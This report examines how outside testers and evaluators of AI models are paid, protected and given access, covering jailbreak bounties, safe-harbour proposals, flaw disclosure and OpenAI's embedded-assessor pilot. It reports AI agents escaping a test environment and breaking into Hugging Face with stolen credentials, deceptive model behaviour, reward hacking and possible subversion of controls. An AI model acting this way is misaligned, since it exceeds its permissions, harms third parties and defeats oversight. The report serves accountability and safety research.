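### Prizes and their conditions

Bounties reward results instead of time, which suits developers because they pay nothing for failed attempts. The average return for testers can be low. Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four winners of its February 2025 public contest. That averages a little under $15 per hour across all participants, and the other 335 won nothing.

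People also enter contests for enjoyment, practice or reputation, so low average pay does not make a contest unfair. But it lets a developer get thousands of hours of attacks for less than one engineer's annual salary.

The biology bounties restrict what testers can disclose. In July 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that made ChatGPT Agent answer all ten of its questions about biological and chemical dangers. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers with several different jailbreaks, and could give smaller awards for partial success. Testers had to apply or be invited, and an NDA covered their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their communications with OpenAI. A bounty for GPT-5 soon afterwards had much the same terms.

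OpenAI had a good reason to keep the prompts and answers secret, but less reason to stop a winner from saying that the safeguards had failed on all ten questions. Secrecy also deprives winners of much of the recognition that could help them find other work. Because the main prize goes to the first success, a second person who spends just as long and finds a different jailbreak may not be paid.

Rules about evidence also affect who gets paid. OpenAI's broader safety bug bounty covers hidden text that hijacks another person's AI agent, but only if the attack works at least half the time. This protects the company from paying for flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works 40% of the time, which would still be very useful to a criminal. If a criminal sent it to five people with equally vulnerable agents, it would succeed against at least one of them about 92% of the time. For some other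 harmful actions by agents, the tester has to show "plausible and material harm", and a tester who misjudges what the company considers material may not be paid.

### Exposure to disturbing material

Red-teamers may spend their days working with descriptions of child abuse, self-harm or terrorism. Gillespie and colleagues compare this with content moderation, in which workers decide which posts a social media site should remove. The public and researchers were slow to notice the psychological harm of moderation, and Gillespie and colleagues fear the same will happen with red-teaming.

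Red-teaming may be harder than moderation in one respect, because red-teamers often have to invent the kind of material that moderators judge. In an early Anthropic exercise, several hundred crowd workers both wrote the attacks and assessed the answers for harm. Someone who writes as an abuser for hours, and gets better at it, could find the work upsetting even if the model refuses every request.

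Gillespie and colleagues did no new fieldwork for their essay, so they cannot say how many red-teamers suffer. The 15 practitioners in *Organization Matters* worked in China, and all had handled harmful AI-generated content. Their average age was 26, and more than half had been red-teaming for less than a year. *Organization Matters* found that the marginalisation of vulnerable red-teamers was one of the problems in this work. It also reviews earlier research which found that ethics work inside technology companies often fell to members of minority groups, went unnoticed by their managers and sometimes led to burnout.

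These findings make the concern credible but do not show its scale. The 15 people were recruited through social networks and referrals, and only some were outside contractors. Neither work compares red-teamers with people in other jobs or counts how many employers offer counselling.

The form of payment could still greatly affect testers' freedom to refuse disturbing tasks. An employee who asks to stop testing prompts about child abuse normally keeps their salary, although they may worry about their manager's opinion. A platform worker paid by the task loses income whenever they skip one. A right to refuse would therefore be worth little to that worker unless the platform offered other tasks or paid for the lost time.

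### Whether payment changes findings

No study appears to have compared what paid and unpaid evaluators find in the same AI model, and the published reports cannot show whether payment affects findings. Apollo Research, which generally charges for its work, has reported deceptive behaviour in GPT-5, and METR, which takes no fees, admits to leaving out some unflattering claims. But they tested different things under different agreements, and nobody knows what either would have written if it had been funded differently.

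Supporters of a common fund therefore look to financial auditing, where companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. Koivula and Tlaie say that research in that field shows a systematic bias towards findings that suit management. They also cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. The case illustrates the risk when an auditor has other business with its client, but one case cannot show how often payment distorts audits.

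In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists published a field experiment that comes closer to testing the idea of a common fund. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid their own pollution inspectors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the inspectors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. Inspectors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several rules at once, it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the central payment and how much from the fear of a second measurement.

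The experiment worked because the researchers could measure the pollution again and discover which inspectors had been wrong. Accountants, too, sometimes learn years later that a set of accounts was false. AI evaluations may have no such check. If an evaluator reports no dangerous behaviour, the model may be safe, or the evaluator may have been too lenient or lacked access. Evaluators also lack shared rules like those of accountants, which makes it harder to show that their judgement was too lenient.

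Evidence from other industries is therefore a good reason to worry about where evaluators' income comes from, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in AI. Researchers could measure the effect by training a model with several hidden flaws and giving it to evaluation teams of similar skill, with the same access and time. The developer would pay some teams, and a common fund would pay the others the same amount. Since the researchers would know the flaws in advance, they could count how many each team found and how many of those appeared in its final report.

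## Testing without permission

Researchers who test the public product from an ordinary account don't need the developer to pay or invite them, but they still depend on the developer for the account. To open one, they must accept terms of service that include a usage policy, which lists what customers may not ask the model to do. The policy often forbids the prompts a test needs. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will write abuse about a religious minority has to ask for some, probably in dozens of wordings, and each attempt may break the rules.

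Developers have a good reason for these rules, because they can rarely tell from a prompt whether a researcher or a bigot wrote it. But people outside the companies have used the kinds of prompts the rules forbid to find serious flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples from released models. Some safeguards failed when users wrote in less widely used languages, and customers could remove a model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service.

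A developer that objects to unauthorised testing can suspend the researcher's account, which may also halt their other work. In the US, it might also sue. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil claims against people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows claims against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unclear how either law applies to someone who has only used prompts to make a chatbot misbehave, so even a researcher with a good defence could face a large legal bill.

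There is less evidence of lawsuits than of suspensions. The legal targets that Longpre and colleagues describe were researchers in ordinary software security. Their closest example from AI is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which the company argued that the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to produce its evidence. OpenAI was the defendant, but its argument could still worry researchers.

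### Seven developers compared in 2024

Longpre and colleagues examined the published policies of seven developers. The results are now history, but they show what an uninvited tester could expect at the time:

| Developer | Promise not to sue researchers | Explained in detail how it enforced its rules | Offered an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some research on model safety | Yes | Yes |
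| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No |
| Cohere | None, though it allowed stress tests if testers reported harmful outputs | No | No |
| Google | None | No | No |
| Inflection | None | No | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith. OpenAI's promise was the broadest, but the company added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to it only after reading an early draft of the paper. It did not make clear exactly what these terms covered.

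To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during research in the public interest. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. The paper omits most details to protect anonymity, but describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author. Southen had found that Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended him without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars, and its bans on credit cards and email addresses made opening a new account difficult.

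These cases do not show how common suspensions were, and the paper notes that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The effect on people who never started a test is even harder to measure. Longpre et al. report, based on conversations among themselves and with colleagues, that some researchers chose milder attacks, worked with text instead of more provocative images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone the rules deterred altogether. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said at an October 2024 workshop that real examples of deterred research would greatly help the case for legal protection, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024).

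### A promise not to sue and a promise not to suspend

Longpre and colleagues asked developers for two commitments. One was a legal safe harbour, in which a company would promise not to sue people for good-faith research. It would treat their tests as authorised under computer-misuse law, make no DMCA claims, and waive any terms of use that forbade the work. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The promise would cover any behaviour of the model, including outputs that the usage policy prohibits.

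A researcher with this protection could still lose their account, so the second commitment, a technical safe harbour, would protect the account. One version would let universities and non-profits approve researchers. The developer could trace each access key to the institution that issued it, and the institution would be responsible for any misuse.

The other version relies on registration and appeals. Suppose a university team wants to test whether a model helps people write convincing scams. It registers its members, its access key, the forbidden topics it will raise and the dates of the study. When the developer's monitoring flags the account, staff look up the registration and check that the institution is real, that the prompts fit the plan and that the team hasn't published flaws without telling the company first. If they suspend the account anyway, the team can appeal, ideally to an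 independent reviewer, and gets an answer within perhaps 30 days.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbours. Eleven months later, Stanford HAI's policy brief *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), by members of the same team, found that no major developer yet offered comprehensive protection. The brief notes that many prominent AI companies had promised the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws.

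No company can promise immunity from prosecution. Generating certain images is a crime in some countries, whatever the purpose. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*). A test for racial bias, for instance, may involve no security flaw.

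### The request for a copyright exemption

Some researchers looked to copyright law for protection that would not depend on the companies. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Register of Copyrights, can exempt particular activities from the DMCA's ban on bypassing technical locks. Security researchers already had an exemption, and in 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne was among the supporters of an exemption for AI research, according to Cohen and Sherrets in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*.

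The Librarian refused the request in October 2024. The Register had accepted that the research was important. But she concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, not from the DMCA, so an exemption would not solve them. The Register suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

The decision's reasoning on suspensions is hard to fault. A company does not need copyright law to close an account for breaking its terms, and an exemption would not have forced the company to reopen it. The decision may reassure researchers a little, since it suggests that the DMCA is less of an obstacle than they feared, but it does not protect them if a developer brings a DMCA claim anyway.

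### One report for a flaw that many models share

A researcher who finds a flaw may not know whom to tell. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted AI with conventional security testing, which has established rules about whom to notify and when. If the flaw is in a model that hundreds of other businesses have built into their products, it is unclear whether the researcher should warn only the developer or those businesses too. If a jailbreak also works on rivals' models, the researcher might need to notify their developers as well.

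In 2025 more than 30 researchers, some of whom had found a flaw in OpenAI's GPT-3.5, proposed a system of coordinated flaw disclosure. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, the lead author, Shayne Longpre, called existing practice "a little bit of the Wild West" and said that some people simply posted their jailbreaks on social media. The plan had three main parts: a standard report with rules of good faith, a safe harbour for those who follow them, and a central hub that would pass reports to everyone affected. The term "flaw" was broad enough to cover racial bias in medical imaging as well as security holes, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

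FLARE-AI, a reporting tool that several universities released in July 2026, puts part of this plan into practice. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a researcher a day or more, because each has its own form. FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form of six required questions and up to 30 optional ones, and shows people only the questions relevant to their case. It then suggests which developers, security bodies and incident databases should receive the report, but the reporter makes the final choice.

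The form asks at the start whether the flaw involves sexual images of children. Even possessing such material is illegal in many places, so the tool doesn't accept it and directs people to the proper authorities.

When the tool launched, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For the rest, the reporter could download a finished report and a list of places to send it. This saves time, but the reporter still has to send the report. Filling in a standard form also doesn't protect the reporter legally unless the developer has separately promised protection. As more organisations join, a report of a working jailbreak will reach more people, any of whom could leak it.

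### What developers protect now

By August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any definite route for reporting jailbreaks. The position at five companies was roughly as follows:

| Developer | Jailbreaks and harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside the public bug bounty; an email address for reports; a separate bounty by application, with an NDA; an open programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
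| OpenAI | A bounty for biological, chemical and similar dangers, by application and with an NDA |
| Google DeepMind | Outside the security programme; feedback buttons in the product |
| Meta | Outside the security programme |
| SpaceXAI | Outside the security programme; an email address for reports |

OpenAI also has its broader safety bounty for hijacked agents and similar problems.

In its public bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic promises not to take legal action against people who look for security flaws in good faith. The programme covers the company's infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report by email with enough detail to reproduce the problem. The promise therefore doesn't clearly cover writing the prompts needed to find a jailbreak, even though Anthropic asks for the report. It also doesn't cover account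 suspensions.

The programme for Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a cyberattack jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure led Anthropic to treat these jailbreaks differently from those involving biological weapons, since the US government had just restricted Fable 5 over a cyber jailbreak. Anthropic could also argue that biological instructions are more dangerous to circulate, though its NDA for biological jailbreaks covers even those it has already fixed.

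Google has argued that a disclosure programme is the wrong way to deal with jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work by several kinds of specialist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after being given a few examples. When they tried Google's feedback buttons, they found no way to describe a method of attack and got no acknowledgement that anyone had read the report.

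Developers who want to offer more can adopt the standard safe harbour for AI research that HackerOne (2026) launched in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises not to sue, grants limited exemptions from its terms of service, and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorised work. The framework covers unintended outputs and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It is optional, whereas new programmes get HackerOne's safe harbour for conventional security research by default, according to the company's *Safe Harbor* guide. Adopting the AI framework does not change the scope of a company's programme. HackerOne named no adopters when it announced the framework.

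Researchers who find conventional security flaws are therefore much better protected than those who find harmful outputs. A researcher who finds a way into a customer database can usually point to a written promise of protection, while one who finds that a chatbot encourages eating disorders usually has no such promise, even though more people may encounter the chatbot's behavior.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

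Even a written promise may not settle whether a researcher acted in good faith. In October 2026 Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools to the US government and companies, said its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems. Fadilpašić reported in *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* (2026) that the agents entered through third-party business software. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives both sides' accounts in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), drawing on the Washington Post, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report.

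According to Cathedral, the agents were working under Anthropic's bug bounty and found a way in within 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced AI models. Cathedral called this a wake-up call for American companies, because ordinary weaknesses in office software had exposed one of the country's most advanced organisations. It said it had followed good security research practice and accessed as little data as possible.

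Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. The intrusion exposed some business contact details and basic account records, but not customers' conversations with Anthropic's models, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. Anthropic said that Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other companies' tools. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off the access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the bounty rules, and not giving a full account of what it had done inside the systems.

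Most of these facts are compatible. Cathedral's 12 hours and Anthropic's several days could both be right if Cathedral counted only the successful attempt. The two companies differ mainly over what the intrusion meant, and each had a commercial interest in its own version, since Cathedral sells protection against such attacks and Anthropic sells a product that customers must trust. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's request and thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that every company that connects outside software to its systems runs this kind of risk, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

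It is unclear which rules Anthropic thought Cathedral had broken, but several of its published rules could apply. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated February 2025, does not cover other companies' systems. The bounty rules require researchers to do only what is needed to prove a flaw exists, to avoid deliberately reading stored messages, and to get written confirmation from Anthropic before telling anyone else about a flaw. The Post had a draft report, though Anthropic may already have agreed to that.

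The rule about minimum proof is probably the hardest to apply. A company would like a security researcher to stop after finding a way in. The researcher may reply that nobody can judge how serious the flaw is without knowing what it exposes, and that the company might dismiss a report that shows only the way in. Reading one salary record could be reasonable proof, but reading a hundred would be hard to defend.

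Anthropic's rules give it "final and sole discretion" to decide whether someone acted in good faith, so the company whose security had failed would also judge the people who exposed the failure. HackerOne, which hosts the bounty, advises against this. Its guide recommends that the two sides try to agree and look to common practice if they cannot, and that the company never withdraw protection afterwards because of a disagreement. An outside arbitrator would be fairer still. But even a generous promise from Anthropic could not have protected Cathedral from a lawsuit by the maker of the other software, because a company can authorise tests only of systems it owns or controls.

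### Whether a safe harbour would protect malicious users

A safe harbour that only promises not to sue would do little to protect criminals who claim to be researchers, because the protection would depend on what they did. Someone who got a model to write malware, told nobody and then used it would have broken the conditions, and the developer could still sue them. The people most likely to obey a ban on testing are those who want to report what they find. Fear of a civil suit probably does little to stop criminals, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

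The objection is stronger against a promise to leave accounts open. A court can take its time examining someone's conduct, but a developer has to decide whether to close an account while the prompts are still arriving. Finding a jailbreak often takes many attempts, so closing accounts can stop an attacker before they succeed. A developer would give up much of that protection if it left open the account of everyone who claimed to be doing research.

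Registration through a recognised institution would exclude most impostors, though not a dishonest member of staff or someone with a stolen access key. It would also exclude many of the people who are best at this work but are known for their jailbreaks rather than for a university post, such as Pliny the Liberator. An appeal open to everyone would be fairer to them, but the developer would have to examine many more doubtful claims. Longpre and colleagues accept that more evidence on these trade-offs is needed.

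A developer could vary the protection with the danger, for instance by vetting people who test for help with biological weapons but not those who test for false legal advice. Vetted testers could still disclose some of their work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep the prompts and harmful answers confidential but let testers warn governments and other affected developers. Testers could also describe their work in general terms once the company had fixed the flaw or had a reasonable time to fix it.

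## Outside assessors inside OpenAI in 2026

An evaluator who works inside a developer at its invitation depends on the company for much more than an account, including a laptop, a desk, internal records and the staff who can explain them, though the evaluator doesn't need a safe harbour to keep the account open. OpenAI agreed to take in outside assessors in November 2026, after a serious security failure, a promise from its chief executive and the dismissal of three of its own safety researchers.

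### The Hugging Face breach and the September pledges

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers and get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

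However, the investigators arrived after the damage was done, and only because OpenAI asked them to. An assessor already working inside the company might have noticed the behaviour before it led to an attack.

In September the heads of the leading companies endorsed that idea. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside reviewers should be able to publish their main findings unedited by the company, according to Stan. Sam Altman followed on 12 September, promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, as NPR later reported.

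Altman's phrase was open to interpretation because employees of a large company don't all have the same access. A junior engineer may know nothing about the next model, but almost any employee can read internal messages and ask a colleague a question without permission. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, published six days later, suggested using the access of the company's own senior risk assessors as a clearer benchmark.

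Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedding "may not amount to much" without enough access and resources, and could also fail if the findings had little influence on a company's decisions. Apollo proposed that evaluators try to verify or refute the developer's specific safety claims, and OpenAI later organised Apollo's own assessment this way.

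### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and called their conduct a "breach of trust". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It gave no details of the violations and did not link the dismissals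 to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

The researchers replied in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the Safety and Security Committee. They denied leaking information to the press, and they gave a separate account of each case:

- **Korbak** said OpenAI had told him, verbally but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, and he made every effort to follow the policies as they stood.
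- **Wang** said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The executive's messages appeared among her own, and when she opened a sensitive one by accident she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. He said that he had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

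Balesni believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. The company denies this, and the public evidence does not settle the matter. OpenAI may have withheld details to protect its staff's privacy or its position in a legal dispute, but without those details outsiders cannot check its account. The researchers have given far more detail, but they are describing their own conduct and have not published the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

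Parts of both accounts could be true. Nobody disputes that Korbak communicated with METR. He may have shared something OpenAI considered confidential while believing that the rules allowed it, especially if the company was still writing those rules. That would explain why OpenAI described the problem as mishandled information and Korbak described it as his work with METR.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or sharply reducing auditors' access. OpenAI continued to work with METR, naming it as an embedded assessor the following month.

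### Why evaluators need employees to talk

An evaluator can learn from records only what someone recorded, and must know that a record exists to ask for it. For example, the logs of a system that monitors AI agents for misbehaviour might show no alerts for a weekend because the system was down. An evaluator could mistake this for good behaviour and never think to ask about an outage unless an engineer mentioned it.

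Conversations can also reveal problems in how information moves through a company. For example, an evaluator who interviewed only OpenAI's leaders before the Hugging Face breach could have missed the unauthorised activity that one of the company's teams had already noticed.

If the rules clearly allow the engineer to discuss monitoring failures, the evaluator will probably hear about the lost weekend. Unclear rules are in one respect worse than a clear ban, which the evaluator can at least report. Under unclear rules, the engineer may stay silent for fear of dismissal, and the evaluator may think there was nothing to report. Wang thinks OpenAI's employees have already learned from the dismissals that working closely with outside safety groups is dangerous. She has an obvious stake in the dispute, and nobody has measured whether staff now say less.

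OpenAI has reasons to regulate these conversations. METR also works with OpenAI's competitors, and an engineer explaining a problem in training might give away a valuable technique. Employees can also be mistaken or have outdated information. A company could manage both risks without leaving employees to guess what they may say, by listing the subjects they must not discuss and checking facts before publication.

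### Negotiating the terms

The companies and evaluators were negotiating over publication while the dispute about the dismissals continued. Stan, citing Reuters, reports that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded reviewers could publish. Ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the reviewers and barring reviewers from working at two developers at once.

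OpenAI told Reuters that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers can say when it has made large cuts. That would improve on the supplier terms it published in 2025, which required written approval before any publication. METR now has arrangements with both companies, so a ban on working at two developers evidently didn't apply to whole organisations, although it might still apply to individuals.

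### The four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced embedded assessments by Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a different task.

Apollo Research is investigating whether models could secretly subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. It will examine four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out.
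3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI gives it a reason to look closely at training. Apollo says the work showed that models can increasingly favour what the grader rewards over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) continues. A model that learns to satisfy its grader may behave differently when its context suggests it is not being graded, though it has not necessarily learned to subvert its developer.

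METR's first task is to look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will look for failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities and devise new experiments, but only within that run and the access agreed with OpenAI. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement for METR to assess OpenAI's monitoring.

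Transluce is examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking in models after training. If these tests are poor, OpenAI could honestly report good results for a dangerous model, so examining them may be a better use of six weeks than running another set of tests.

Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. It will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models to help monitor and debug training. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. The work could still make the models safer, but it would be less useful to the public as an independent check. Mowshowitz also mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying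 Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined.

Transluce has described its terms most fully. In the table, a dash marks a term that remains unclear.

| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months | – | – | Six weeks from early December |
| Staff | Six | Interpretability researchers | – | People whom OpenAI has approved |
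| Models and records | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and records of changes to training | Model internals | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety case documents |
| Who grants further access | OpenAI, in continuing talks | – | – | OpenAI, on request |
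| Payment | –; it generally charges for its work | – | –; its policy is to refuse money from AI companies | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Contact with employees | Approved staff; it must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others | – | – | – |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | – | – | OpenAI may request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
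| Limits on unreleased models | – | – | – | It may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Appeal to the board's safety committee | – | – | – | Yes, after executives or directly |

OpenAI has also published general protocols for the programme, covering a secure on-site environment, conversations with employees, dispute resolution, and periods for disclosure before publication. Some of the details missing from the table may therefore be the same for several assessors.

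### A finding the public may not see

Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses internally but has not released, but it may publish findings only about released models. If it found that OpenAI's tests had missed deception in the internal model, it could tell the company but not the public. This is a serious gap because a finding about a model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach would remain private, however dangerous the model was to people outside the company.

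As another check under the agreement, Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redaction first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the committee. It can also approach the committee directly.

Nathan Labenz had no such formal route when he took his worries about GPT-4 to a board member. The committee will at least have a written report and a defined role in the dispute. But it is part of OpenAI, so no outsider would decide the appeal. If the committee sided with the executives, Transluce could still tell the public that OpenAI's restrictions had meaningfully affected its conclusions.

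### What assessors may publish from a conversation

Apollo Research has agreed that it may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

In the example of the engineer who says the monitoring system was down for a weekend, Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to the outage. If OpenAI agreed, readers would get an official statement instead of an anonymous remark. Apollo could also check the monitoring records for a gap and publish what it found without an attestation. If it could not confirm the gap and OpenAI refused to attest to it, Apollo could not publish the engineer's claim, but it could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

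The rule prevents a remark misunderstood at lunch from becoming a published finding, and it gives Apollo a reason to check what people tell it. An attestation also makes the company answerable for a statement in a way that a casual conversation does not.

It works less well for facts that only employees know. An engineer might say that a manager had ignored a warning in a meeting that nobody recorded. OpenAI would then have to attest to something embarrassing or let Apollo report that it refused. Apollo's public summary rules out redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable, but mentions no similar limit on refusals to attest.

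A request for attestation could also expose the employee, because OpenAI would learn that someone had mentioned the warning and might guess who if Apollo had spoken to only a few people. After the dismissals, that possibility alone could discourage staff from volunteering information. A clear promise not to punish people for good-faith conversations with assessors would help, as would letting assessors combine several questions in one request.

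### Objections to the pilot

NPR reported that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors had very narrow scopes and only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts them but is not on Apollo's approved list.

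Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages could show whether a team had raised an alarm and who had responded. They also contain personal matters and secrets unrelated to an assessment. A company could address both concerns by opening the channels about training, monitoring and incidents, or by searching for messages on topics the assessor chose. With the second option, the assessor would have to trust the company's search, but would still see far more than under a complete ban.

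Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. This admission makes it harder for OpenAI to present the pilot as fulfilling Altman's pledge. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI instead presented the pilot as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which he suspects is a retreat from the stronger promise. He still welcomed the pilot because the assessors were credible, their investigations were valuable, and OpenAI had invited them voluntarily.

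OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Its spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expected to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learned with the industry. OpenAI also pointed out that assessors may ask to speak to people not on the approved list and may seek official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its frontier assurance work, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

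The reply is partly right. The industry had not agreed on a standard for embedding, and a short pilot is a sensible way to find security problems before giving outsiders access to everything. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI chose terms so far from its chief executive's promise, because the evaluators' open letter and Apollo's principles already contained detailed proposals. The case for starting small would also be stronger if OpenAI had published a timetable for widening access, with conditions the assessors could meet.

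### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's announcement had listed selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo had earlier said that even the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

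Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo quoted in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), writing that the access on offer was less than OpenAI had announced and "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

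Some of the disagreement may be about the word "initial". OpenAI had divided Apollo's work into stages, so it could have meant to start with a small part of training and add more later. Meinke's phrase "the full scope" suggests that Apollo did not understand the offer that way. An agreed list of models, records and dates would have let outsiders see which side changed its position.

The scope matters a great deal for the claims Apollo is testing. Apollo could refute the claim that training gave models no incentive for subversion with one clear example, but to support it, Apollo has to examine enough of the training to make a missed example unlikely. Suppose a training run has ten parts and one of them rewards deception. An assessor who sees one part chosen at random has a one in ten chance of seeing the part that rewards deception, and the chance could be lower if the developer chooses. Finding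 no problem in that part would therefore be very weak evidence about the whole run, and even weaker evidence about other models.

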